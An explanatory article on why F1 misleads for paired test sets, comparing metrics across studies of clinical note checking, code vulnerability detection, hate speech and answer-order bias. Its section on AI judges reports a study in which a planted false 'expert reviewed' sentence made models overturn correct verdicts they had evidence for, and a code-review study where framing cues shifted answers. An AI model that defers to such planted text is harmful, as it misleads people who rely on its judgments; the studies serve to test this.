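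The table shows results on MS-Test, averaged over the four configurations, for the three models with the highest F1 and the three with the highest both-correct rate. The last two columns are balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation.

| Model | F1 | Notes flagged | Both-correct rate | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.68 | 94% | 5.5% | 0.51 | 0.06 |
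| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.67 | 94% | 5.9% | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.61 | 62% | 22.6% | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.50 | 45% | 20.3% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 0.49 | 36% | 24.3% | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The three models with the highest F1 have the three lowest both-correct rates of the 15. A hospital that chose by F1 would pick a model that flags about 19 in 20 notes. It would also rank the general-purpose Gemma 3-27B (F1 0.60) above its medically trained counterpart, MedGemma 27B (0.50), although MedGemma got both notes right in 20.3% of the pairs and Gemma in 10.8%.

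Zhang and Beheshti traced this reversal to the flag rate, the share of notes that a model calls erroneous. Over the 60 combinations of model and test set, the flag rate correlated at +0.85 with F1 and at −0.49 with the both-correct rate. F1 and the both-correct rate barely correlated overall (−0.06), but the correlation varied by test set. It was −0.66 on MS-Test, −0.23 on MedRECT-JA, −0.14 on MedErrBench-CN and +0.31 on MedErrBench-EN. On three of the four sets, none of the top three models by F1 was also in the top three by both-correct rate. The exception was again MedErrBench-EN, where the stronger models had some real ability. UltraMedical 70B got 43.7% of the pairs right there and also had one of the three best F1 scores.

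Changing the prompt affected F1 much more than the ability to tell the notes apart. When always choosing its most probable next word, MedGemma 27B flagged 74.7% of the MS-Test notes under the neutral prompt and had an F1 of 0.69. Under the conservative prompt, it flagged 13.7% and its F1 fell to 0.30, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. How readily a model flagged notes also varied with the test set and its language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, so a single threshold correction would not suit both.

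Zhang and Beheshti asked the models to quote the passage that was wrong. When a model flagged both notes in an MS-Test pair, it still quoted the erroneous sentence from the erroneous note in 70% of pairs on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of these pairs, it also quoted the corrected sentence from the clean note as an error. The researchers do not take the quotations as proof that a model understood what it cited.

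The both-correct rate for Llama 3.1-70B on MedErrBench-EN ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four configurations, so one run with one prompt is weak evidence about a model. But with each prompt, at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25%.

Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a proprietary OpenAI model from August 2025, on MS-Test, once with each prompt. It got both notes right in 42.3% of the pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model, and its balanced accuracy was 0.69. Its F1 was 0.66, lower than Gemma 3-4B's and lower than the F1 of 0.69 for always answering "error". This is weak evidence about proprietary models as a group, because it comes from two runs of one model that may have seen the notes in training. It does show that F1 can rank a model below a much less capable one.

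### Why a both-correct rate below 25% can still mean some skill

Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern in code, with stronger models. Each pair consisted of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. They ran seven models through commercial services on six test sets, and another 61 open models on the largest set. Across the 42 combinations of the seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions. Its correlation with the both-correct rate was +0.16, with an interval that includes zero.

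However, they object to using a coin flip as the baseline. A model that flags each function with probability p, regardless of its content, gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. That share is 25% for a coin flip but only 9% for a model that flags nine functions in ten. They therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones and call the difference the net score, which is zero for any model that ignores the input, whatever its flag rate. These are the results on 1,000 pairs for three of the models and two hypothetical ones.

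| Model | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

Opus 4.8 has a lower both-correct rate than random guessing. But when it gives the two functions in a pair different answers, it is right about nine times out of ten, compared with half the time for random guessing. The small Qwen3-8B also has a higher both-correct rate than Opus 4.8, because a model that answers more erratically gets more pairs right by luck. Opus 4.8 has the higher net score.

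The finding that 13 of 15 clinical models fall below 25% is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. UltraMedical 70B got 24.3% of the MS-Test pairs right, slightly fewer than random guessing would, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The independence ratio has a similar weakness. A low ratio shows that the text common to both members of a pair largely decides the answers, but a model with a low ratio may still distinguish the two to some extent. The ratio was below 1 in all 60 clinical combinations and averaged 0.73. The figures in the table imply a ratio of 0.56 for Opus 4.8, although its net score is among the best of the 68 models.

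A model can still earn a top F1 while barely telling the classes apart. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six code test sets, but on those five it classified both functions in a pair correctly only 8% to 12% of the time. For 37 of the 68 models, Cichoń and Dmitruk could not distinguish the net score from zero, and these models' flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%. Problems with the test sets may explain some of the low scores. Many functions are vulnerable only because of the code that calls them, earlier researchers found many wrong labels in such collections, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs.

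### Why pair accuracy adds little when a model is accurate

Wang and Song seem to reach the opposite conclusion in their study of hate speech. On 2,046 published HateCheck pairs and 2,438 pairs of film reviews, they compared pair accuracy, the share of pairs a model got entirely right, with the product of its accuracy on the originals and its accuracy on the edited versions. The two figures never differed by more than 0.008. On the film reviews, for example, DeepSeek Flash was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. The product is 87.9%, and the model got 87.7% of the pairs right. Wang and Song conclude that pair accuracy gives little information beyond accuracy on single items.

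Arithmetic explains most of the difference between the two studies. If a model gets a share a of the originals and a share b of the edited versions right, the lower limit that Wei and colleagues give for its pair accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right both times, is a + b − 1. The product ab exceeds that limit by exactly (1 − a)(1 − b). For DeepSeek Flash on the film reviews, this gap is 0.045 × 0.080, or 0.36 percentage points, so its pair accuracy could not have fallen further than that below the product, however strongly its two answers depended on each other. For a clinical model that is right on 60% of one kind of note and 50% of the other, pair accuracy can fall 20 points below the product.

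In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) worked out these limits for contrast sets in general and calculated how likely each value between them is if the right answers fall at random among the items. With 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers out of 200 and 45 fully correct pairs has at least as many fully correct pairs as 93% of such random arrangements. For a model with 150 right answers and 55 fully correct pairs, the figure is only 37%. The second model has more right answers and more fully correct pairs, but it gets fewer pairs right than expected from its accuracy.

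The amount by which response bias can raise F1 shrinks in the same way. On a balanced test set, models with the same balanced accuracy have the same sum of sensitivity and specificity, but they can divide that sum differently. In each row below, the lowest F1 belongs to a model that never flags a negative, and the highest to one that never misses a positive.

| Balanced accuracy | Possible F1 | Possible both-correct rate |
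|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 to 0.69 | 10% to 55% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 50% to 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 80% to 90% |
| 0.96 | 0.958 to 0.962 | 92% to 96% |

The clinical models fall mostly in the first row, with balanced accuracies between 0.45 and 0.71 across all 240 runs. Wang and Song's four models are close to the last row. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that at a balanced accuracy of about 0.90, response bias can inflate F1 only a little, and the both-correct rate has to be high.

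Pairs are still useful when accuracy is high, since Wang and Song's models changed some verdicts when only the group named in a sentence changed. Wang and Song found the correlation between a model's errors on the two members of a pair more informative than pair accuracy. For Hy4 Preview on label-preserving HateCheck pairs, the correlation was 0.55, although pair accuracy exceeded the product of the two members' accuracies by only 0.007. Most of these pairs join a plain sentence to a version with altered spelling, and when Hy4 missed one, it tended to miss the other, which suggests a consistent misjudgement rather than random errors.

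### Would balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation have exposed the problem?

Sensitivity and specificity, or their average, balanced accuracy, would have revealed that a model barely tells the classes apart, without any paired test items. A model that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, or the reverse, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 on any test set. In 178 of the 240 clinical runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was 0.6 or lower. On MS-Test, the five models with the highest both-correct rates also have the five highest average balanced accuracies.

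The agreement is no accident, because balanced accuracy contains the net score. Sensitivity is the share of pairs that a model gets right plus the share in which it flags both members. The share of negatives that it wrongly flags, 1 − specificity, is the share of pairs in which it flags both plus the share it reverses. Subtracting one from the other removes the pairs in which it flags both:

net score = both-correct rate − reversed rate = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

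Powers calls this quantity informedness. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that informedness and balanced accuracy measure the same thing on different scales. Zhang and Beheshti's own results include balanced accuracy, which separates discriminative ability from systematic bias, so they go too far when they call pairwise evaluation "the only way" to do this in tasks this hard.

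The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the model's answers. It runs from −1 to +1 and uses all four cells of the table of outcomes:

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For a model that always gives one answer this is zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells with tiny numbers, let these shrink, and arrive at zero, the same value as for a coin toss. Chicco and colleagues later derived how the coefficient relates to balanced accuracy. With π again for the share of positives and p for the share of items that the model flags,

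Matthews correlation = √(π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Of two models with the same informedness, the one with the more lopsided answers has the higher Matthews correlation, because the square root grows as p approaches 0 or 1. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticises the coefficient for this. The clinical study contains an example. In one configuration on MS-Test, Gemma 3-4B flagged 98.7% of the notes and had a balanced accuracy of 0.51, while UltraMedical 8B flagged 66.2% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Gemma's Matthews correlation was still slightly higher, at 0.092 against 0.087, although it cleared only 7 of the 286 clean notes. Both values are close to zero, which correctly indicates that both models are weak, but the coefficient is a poor guide to which of two weak models is better.

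When positives are rare, balanced accuracy can be high even if most of a detector's flags are false alarms. If one test item in a hundred is positive, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but only about one in six of its flags is right. Its Matthews correlation is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.29 because of those false alarms. Macro F1 also penalizes a model that always gives the same answer, because the class it never chooses scores zero. Always answering "yes" on a balanced set gives a macro F1 of 0.33. In the configuration just described, Gemma 3-4B had a higher ordinary F1 than UltraMedical 70B (0.69 against 0.65) but a much lower macro F1 (0.37 against 0.64).

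Pairs matter more for building the test set than for calculating the score. On an ordinary collection of code, a model might reach a high balanced accuracy because vulnerable functions tend to come from certain projects or have a certain length. In a pair, both functions come from the same place and share most of their text, so a model that relies on such features gives both the same answer, and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. A model can still exploit differences introduced by the repair itself. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the repaired function is the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs, because repairs usually add code, so a rule that labels the shorter function as vulnerable is right in those pairs using length alone.

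## Are the highest-scoring models the most affected by spurious cues?

The highest-scoring models can be the most affected, because a spurious cue sometimes helps a model on the test, as length does in Cichoń and Dmitruk's code pairs. Length would no longer give that advantage in a collection where repairs remove code. In studies of language models, the highest-scoring model is the most affected by a cue in some settings and the least affected in others.

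### Why using a cue can raise the score

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes the problem with a small statistical model. Each item is equally likely to be positive or negative and has two kinds of feature. Real features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, while the relation of spurious features to the label can change between training and use. Both kinds are normally distributed, with a mean above zero for positive items and equally far below zero for negative ones.

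The simplest version has one real feature, r, and one cue, c. Both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each has mean +1 for positive items and −1 for negative items.

A classifier that ignores the cue answers "positive" when r is above zero. It is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The best classifier uses both features. Because they are equally informative and independent given the label, it adds them and answers "positive" when r + c is above zero. For a positive item, the sum has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its mean is 2/√2 = √2 standard deviations above zero. The best classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(√2) = 0.92. F1 equals accuracy in this example because the classes are balanced and the two kinds of error are equally common.

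If the cue reverses, so that its mean is −1 for positive items and +1 for negative ones, the sum r + c has mean zero for both classes. The classifier that scored 92% is then right half the time, while the classifier that ignores the cue still scores 84%.

A classifier can also give the cue a fraction w of the weight it gives the real feature. Its accuracy is then Φ((1 + w)/√(1 + w²)) when the cue has its usual relationship to the label, Φ(1/√(1 + w²)) when the cue carries no information about the label, and Φ((1 − w)/√(1 + w²)) when the relationship reverses.

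| Weight on the cue, relative to the real feature | Cue points the usual way | Cue carries no information | Cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 increases F1 by one point on the ordinary test but lowers it by 17 points when the cue reverses. Two classifiers can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the cue even when most developers would ignore the difference in their F1 scores. The ranking also depends on the test set: the classifier that relies most on the cue ranks first if the test set contains the same coincidence as the training data, and last if the cue carries no information there.

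Counterfactual pairs distinguish the two classifiers whichever way the cue points. If an edit changes the sign of c and leaves r alone, the classifier that adds the two features changes its answer whenever c is further from zero than r. This happens in exactly half of the pairs, because the two distances have the same distribution. The classifier with the higher F1 therefore has a flip rate of 50%, and the other has a flip rate of zero.

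Joshi and He point out that ordinary training cannot prevent this, because both features play the same role in the training data. Adding label-changing pairs to the training data removes the weight on the cue if the edits change every real feature. But if editors always reverse the label in the same way, such as by inserting a negation, the real features they leave unchanged look as spurious as the cue. Joshi and He prove that the resulting classifier can do worse than one trained without edited examples.

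### A suggested verdict reorders four judges

The two-feature model shows that an inversion is possible, but not how often language models produce one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example. The study tested language models as judges of whether AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, had completed their tasks. The judge received a record of everything the agent had done and could check it by running code, querying a database or opening files. Separate automatic checks supplied the right answer.

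The four judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, and the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025. Each judged about 980 items from five datasets three times, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion. The expert's conclusion was always the opposite of the verdict the judge had reached alone.

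The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right and true whenever the judge had been wrong. Brown and colleagues scored the judges by accuracy, not F1, and calculated it in two ways. One counts every note. The other counts only the false notes and shows the worst case, in which someone places misleading notes only where they do harm.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Right verdicts overturned | Accuracy, false notes only | Accuracy, all notes |
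|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false ones. Anyone who picked a judge by its accuracy without notes would have picked the one that misleading notes could harm most. Even with helpful notes included, Opus lost 14 points and finished last.

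However, the more accurate judges in the table are not always more easily swayed. Sonnet 4.6, the second most accurate, had the fewest correct verdicts overturned. The four models' accuracies are within six points of each other, while the share of overturned verdicts ranges from 11% to 38%. Brown and colleagues conclude that susceptibility does not follow capability.

Sonnet's flips also nearly cancelled out, an effect that can hide flips behind a steady F1. The notes changed 78 of its verdicts from right to wrong and 81 from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely moved even though 159 of its 978 verdicts (16%) changed.

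Part of Sonnet's advantage may come from the test material. Sonnet 4.6 produced the work that the judges assessed in two of the five datasets, SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which supply over 600 of the 980 items. Models tend to prefer their own output. Readers can use the per-dataset counts to exclude these two datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note, other three datasets | Right verdicts overturned |
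|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 77% | 40% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 41% |

Here the most and least accurate judges are equally easy to sway, and Qwen3-235B has the lowest accuracy both without notes and with false ones. Opus still loses far more accuracy than its accuracy without notes would suggest, but it no longer falls from first place to last.

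Accuracy may give so little protection because a judge can assess the work correctly and still defer to an expert. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare the transcript of each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge gathered the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then adopted the expert's verdict anyway. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the expert's note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work because the expert had said it failed.

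The two Claude judges also lost more correct verdicts on items they investigated longer, while the two open-weight judges lost fewer on such items. A test without notes measures how well a judge finds and reads evidence, but not whether it keeps its conclusion when contradicted, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

The size of the effect depends on the wording. When Brown and colleagues replaced the confident expert's remark with one from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete, the share of correct verdicts that changed fell from 26% to 8%.

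### Who wrote the code, and what an earlier check found

Unlike the study of judges, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, June 2026), a study of code review, reports F1. It tested whether eight models could tell if pieces of code were vulnerable when only the text around the code changed. The models date from late 2024 (Llama 3.3) to early 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Next).

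For C and C++, Shahriar and colleagues used the PrimeVul pairs, on which always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 0.67. For Java and Python, they had only vulnerable code (1,242 and 970 pieces), so they could measure recall but not F1. They tested three kinds of cue, each with two wordings, and each wording had a reassuring version and an alarming one.

| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
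|---|---|---|
| Author, security | A principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author, track record | A long-time contributor with thousands of accepted changes | A first-time contributor whose earlier work had been rejected |
| Framing, consequences | Recognising safe code avoids delays | Missing a vulnerability can lead to a breach |
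| Framing, task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |
| Earlier verdict, implied | The code passed the checks before merging | The code did not pass them |

Shahriar and colleagues define susceptibility as the gap in recall between the two versions, divided by the model's recall with a neutral prompt. Averaged over models and languages, it was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. All eight models flagged more of the vulnerable code under the alarming framing. The other cues had less uniform effects. GPT-5.2, for example, caught more vulnerabilities when the prompt named the security engineer as the author.

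The cues did not help the models tell vulnerable code from repaired code. In the C and C++ results, the false positive rate, which is the share of repaired functions that a model wrongly flagged, rose by 0.99 points for each one-point rise in recall. This was measured over 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, with a correlation of 0.965. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cue to a volume knob, since it changes a model's answers by shifting its response bias.

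When told that a function had a junior author or had failed a check, the models flagged more of the repaired functions as well as more of the vulnerable ones. Such cues could be a fair reason to look harder, but looking harder at a repaired function should not turn up a vulnerability. GPT-5.2 switched nine vulnerable functions from "safe" to "vulnerable" after reading that the security engineer wrote them, but it named the actual flaw in only two.

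A shift in response bias can raise F1, as the clinical rankings showed. With the neutral prompt, Llama 3.3 caught 52% of the vulnerable functions, wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired ones and had an F1 of 0.52. When the prompt attributed the code to a first-time contributor, the model caught 85% and wrongly flagged 80%, and its F1 rose to 0.64. The F1 difference (original minus edited) is −0.13, which looks like an improvement.

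The next table uses the full results to rank the eight models by F1, by F1 difference and by a lower limit on the flip rate. It covers the statement that recognising safe code avoids delays, one of the strongest cues. As in the greeting example, the lower limit comes from the net changes. If recall falls from 91% to 54%, at least 37% of the vulnerable functions received a new verdict. The last column shows the absolute recall gap on C and C++ between a reassuring and an alarming version, averaged over all six contrasts.

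| Model | F1, neutral prompt | Functions flagged, neutral prompt | F1 difference | Flip rate, at least | Average recall gap, all cues (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 86% | 0.06 | 16% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.07 | 20% | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 91% | 0.13 | 36% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62 | 68% | 0.09 | 17% | 12 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 0.62 | 82% | 0.09 | 36% | 23 |
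| Llama 3.3 | 0.52 | 51% | 0.34 | 42% | 32 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 0.44 | 39% | 0.18 | 24% | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.41 | 30% | 0.11 | 11% | 20 |

The two models with the highest F1 have the smallest F1 differences and the smallest average recall gaps. The three with the lowest F1 are the only ones that Shahriar and colleagues place in the highest band of susceptibility for every cue. By these measures, the highest-scoring models are not the most affected, and the rank correlation between F1 and the F1 difference is about −0.7. However, the rank correlation between F1 and the lower limit on the flip rate is about zero. DeepSeek has the lowest F1 and the lowest limit, while Llama 4 has the third-highest F1 and one of the highest limits.

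The flag rates explain much of this disagreement. DeepSeek initially flagged only 30% of the functions, so a reassuring sentence could remove few flags. Llama 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and 91% of the repaired ones, so it had many flags to lose. Its F1 of 0.65 is slightly worse than that of a program that always answers "vulnerable", and its balanced accuracy is 0.50. The F1 ranking therefore largely reflects how often each model flags functions, and it cannot show whether skilled detectors resist cues better than unskilled ones. With eight models, the correlations would be weak evidence anyway.

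A model that flags nearly everything also has little room to respond to alarming cues. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations false notes from a code analyser, on other PrimeVul pairs, and scored the verdicts by accuracy. False assurances that a missing safety check was present cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, partly because some models already flagged almost every function. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, and found that false assurances still moved them more (by 0.16 on average). This suggests that a shift in readiness to flag doesn't fully explain the effect of the notes, since such a shift would work about equally in both directions.

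### Why accurate models have less room to flip

The best evidence that the highest-scoring models are not generally the most affected by spurious cues comes from a much larger comparison. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, October 2026) examined 41 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The cue was the order of the options, and the score was accuracy.

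They asked each question once for each rotation of its options, so every option appeared once in every position. They counted a flip when the text of the model's chosen option differed between any two rotations, even if the letter stayed the same. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four rotations, so it chose heat, electrical energy, solar energy and light in turn.

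Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The highest-scoring models' answers depended least on the order.

Arithmetic accounts for some of this. If a model gives different answers to the two members of a label-preserving pair, at least one of them is wrong. Every flip therefore uses up at least one error, and

flip rate ≤ error rate on the originals + error rate on the edited copies

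A detector that is wrong on 4% of the originals and 4% of the copies can flip on at most 8% of the pairs. One that is wrong on 25% of each can flip on anything from none to 50%. For yes-or-no answers the relation is exact, because a flip then involves exactly one error:

flip rate = error rate on the originals + error rate on the copies − 2 × share of pairs wrong both times

Ok and colleagues show that with K rotations and an average accuracy of A over all of them, the flip rate cannot exceed K × (1 − A). For four options and an average accuracy of 90%, the limit is 40%. At an average accuracy of 75% or less, the limit reaches 100% and no longer restricts the flip rate.

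They then tested whether the limit explains the whole correlation. They divided each flip rate by its limit, shuffled the results among the combinations with the same number of options, and recalculated the correlation with accuracy. With two options, the correlation was −0.76 in the shuffled data and −0.74 in the real data, so the limit alone could produce the pattern. With four options and an accuracy of 75% or less, where no limit applies, the correlation was zero in the shuffled data and −0.88 in the real data. The limit therefore doesn't fully explain the relationship between accuracy and stability, at least when there are four options.

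Uncertainty probably explains the link between accuracy and flips. Flips were concentrated on questions for which the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, and accurate models have fewer such questions. The gap between these probabilities separated questions whose answers flipped from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85. It also separated them, though less well, among questions that the model got wrong in every rotation.

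The two-option result matters most for detectors, because they also choose between two answers. After Ok and colleagues divided the flip rate by its limit, it showed no clear relation to accuracy (0.15, with an interval that includes zero). Accurate models flipped less because they made fewer errors, which lowered the limit, but their flip rates were not a smaller share of that limit. A high score therefore shows how large the flip rate could be but gives hardly any information about where below that limit it lies.

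High accuracy on the original test set alone does not guarantee a low flip rate, because the limit also depends on the score on the edited copies, which most developers never measure. The classifier that adds the real feature and the cue has an error rate of 8% on the originals and 50% after the cue reverses, so its flip rate can be as high as 58%, and it is 50%. Opus 4.7 had an error rate of 24% without notes and 38% with all notes, which allows a flip rate of up to 62%, and 45% of its verdicts changed.

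Larger models also tend to flip less when the cue is the form of the question. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) measured how often models changed a text's label after researchers reordered the options, rearranged the prompt or reversed the question's wording. The flip rate was 10.5% to 25.4% for a model with 8 billion parameters and averaged just over 5% for one with 405 billion.

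Evidence about newer commercial models is limited. Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from 2026 on 535 questions, with the answer options in four rotations. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its chosen option on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 11.6% and GPT-6 Luna on 34.2%. These models can also answer differently when the same question is repeated unchanged. For Sol and Terra, repeating a question changed about as many answers as reordering its options did, so Ok and colleagues did not compare the three models with the open models.

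### When the inversion appears

Over a full set of rotations of the answer options, the right answer occupies every position equally often, so a preference for position A cannot raise the score. This matches the column of the first table in which the cue carries no information, where the classifier that uses the cue least scores highest. In the two-feature model, the classifier that relies most on the cue can score highest only when the cue predicts the label in the test set, as length does in the code pairs or a director's name may in film reviews.

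The judges show another way this can happen, without such a coincidence. Their test contained no expert notes until Brown and colleagues added them, so the original accuracy did not depend on whether a judge tended to defer to such notes. The four accuracies were close together and well below 100%, so every judge had ample room to flip, and susceptibility could have either risen or fallen with accuracy.

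Models with similar scores can also differ in how much spurious cues affect them. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 and several sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The models had to choose the better of two answers, and the cue was either a phrase such as "let me think" between the answers or a short false argument after them. More accurate models tended to keep more of their choices when the cue was added. But DeepSeek-R1-32B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B, kept its choice nearly 15 percentage points less often.

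The overall trend in that study is less informative than it looks because Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy measured after the cue. A model that changes right answers to wrong ones loses both accuracy and stability, so the two would be correlated even if accuracy without the cue did not predict stability.

*FLEX* (2025), a test of social bias, compared models on ordinary benchmark questions and on versions with prompts designed to provoke biased answers. The ranking of two small models reversed between them: Llama 3 8B was 7.5 points more accurate than Mistral 7B on the ordinary questions but 4.0 points less accurate on the altered versions. GPT-4 was comparatively steady, so here too the strongest model was not the most affected.

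A model such as Llama 4 can rank near the top on F1 by flagging almost everything, which would not earn it a high accuracy on a balanced test set. It may then look robust to an alarming cue and fragile to a reassuring one.

It becomes harder to find a higher-scoring detector that is more affected than a lower-scoring one as accuracy on both the originals and the edited copies approaches 100%. For example, if one detector is right on 96% of each set and another on 75% of each, the better one can flip on at most 8% of the pairs. It can be the more affected only if the weaker one flips on fewer than 8%, although the weaker one's errors would allow up to 50%. If both detectors are right 75% of the time, their scores don't indicate which is more affected.

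## What does a counterfactual flip rate show, and how is it computed?

A counterfactual flip rate shows how often a model changes its answer when someone changes a detail that should not matter. Accuracy and F1 can at best give an upper bound on this rate, so measuring the effect of a detail requires changing it and comparing the answers.

Like CheckList's invariance tests, the comparison needs no labels, so a moderation team can run it on yesterday's comments. Without labels, however, a low flip rate does not show that the classifier's predictions are correct.

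### Making the pairs

The tester first picks one cue and decides how to put it into the text. Most cues also convey other information. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested language models that screen job applicants, approve loans and triage patients, using names to signal race and gender. They point out that such names also suggest social class and vary in familiarity, so a flip after a name swap can't be attributed to race or gender alone. Writing "female" into the text avoids this problem but can produce phrases that people wouldn't normally write.

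Testers can then make the edits by filling one sentence template with different groups, swapping a field in a real record, or adding a phrase to existing text. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) put "The Indian person said", or the same words with one of four other ethnicities, in front of each of 3,000 online comments and asked models whether the result was hateful. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was 95% accurate on the plain comments. It changed its answer on 24.0% of them when the speaker was African-American and on 12.4% when the speaker was Singaporean. Some of the flips may have happened because the phrase turns a remark into a quotation, but that does not explain the gap between the two rates, because both versions are quotations. A control edit such as "The person said" would have measured directly how many flips came from the quotation alone.

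The tester then checks that the edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Malik and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B rewrite the comments in five dialects, and about 2.5% of the 15,000 rewrites were refusals or nonsense. If a refusal replaces a hateful comment, the classifier should change its answer. Some fluent rewrites may also change the correct answer. In one published example, a wish to shoot children became a call for a "British bashing", and the verdict changed from hateful to not hateful. The new text is still violent, but less so, so the flip is poor evidence that the classifier reacted to dialect alone.

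Checking which cases can be validly swapped usually shrinks the collection. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, varied the speaker's gender for a set of political statements. They began with 9,223 statements whose speaker had a recorded occupation and kept 8,243, after dropping those from groups or organisations and those whose text or job title revealed the speaker's gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the gender of emergency patients and left 22 cases unpaired, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints. This step is hard in medicine because a patient's sex can be a legitimate reason for a different decision. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, therefore write down in advance which differences between patients a doctor could defend as reasons for a different decision.

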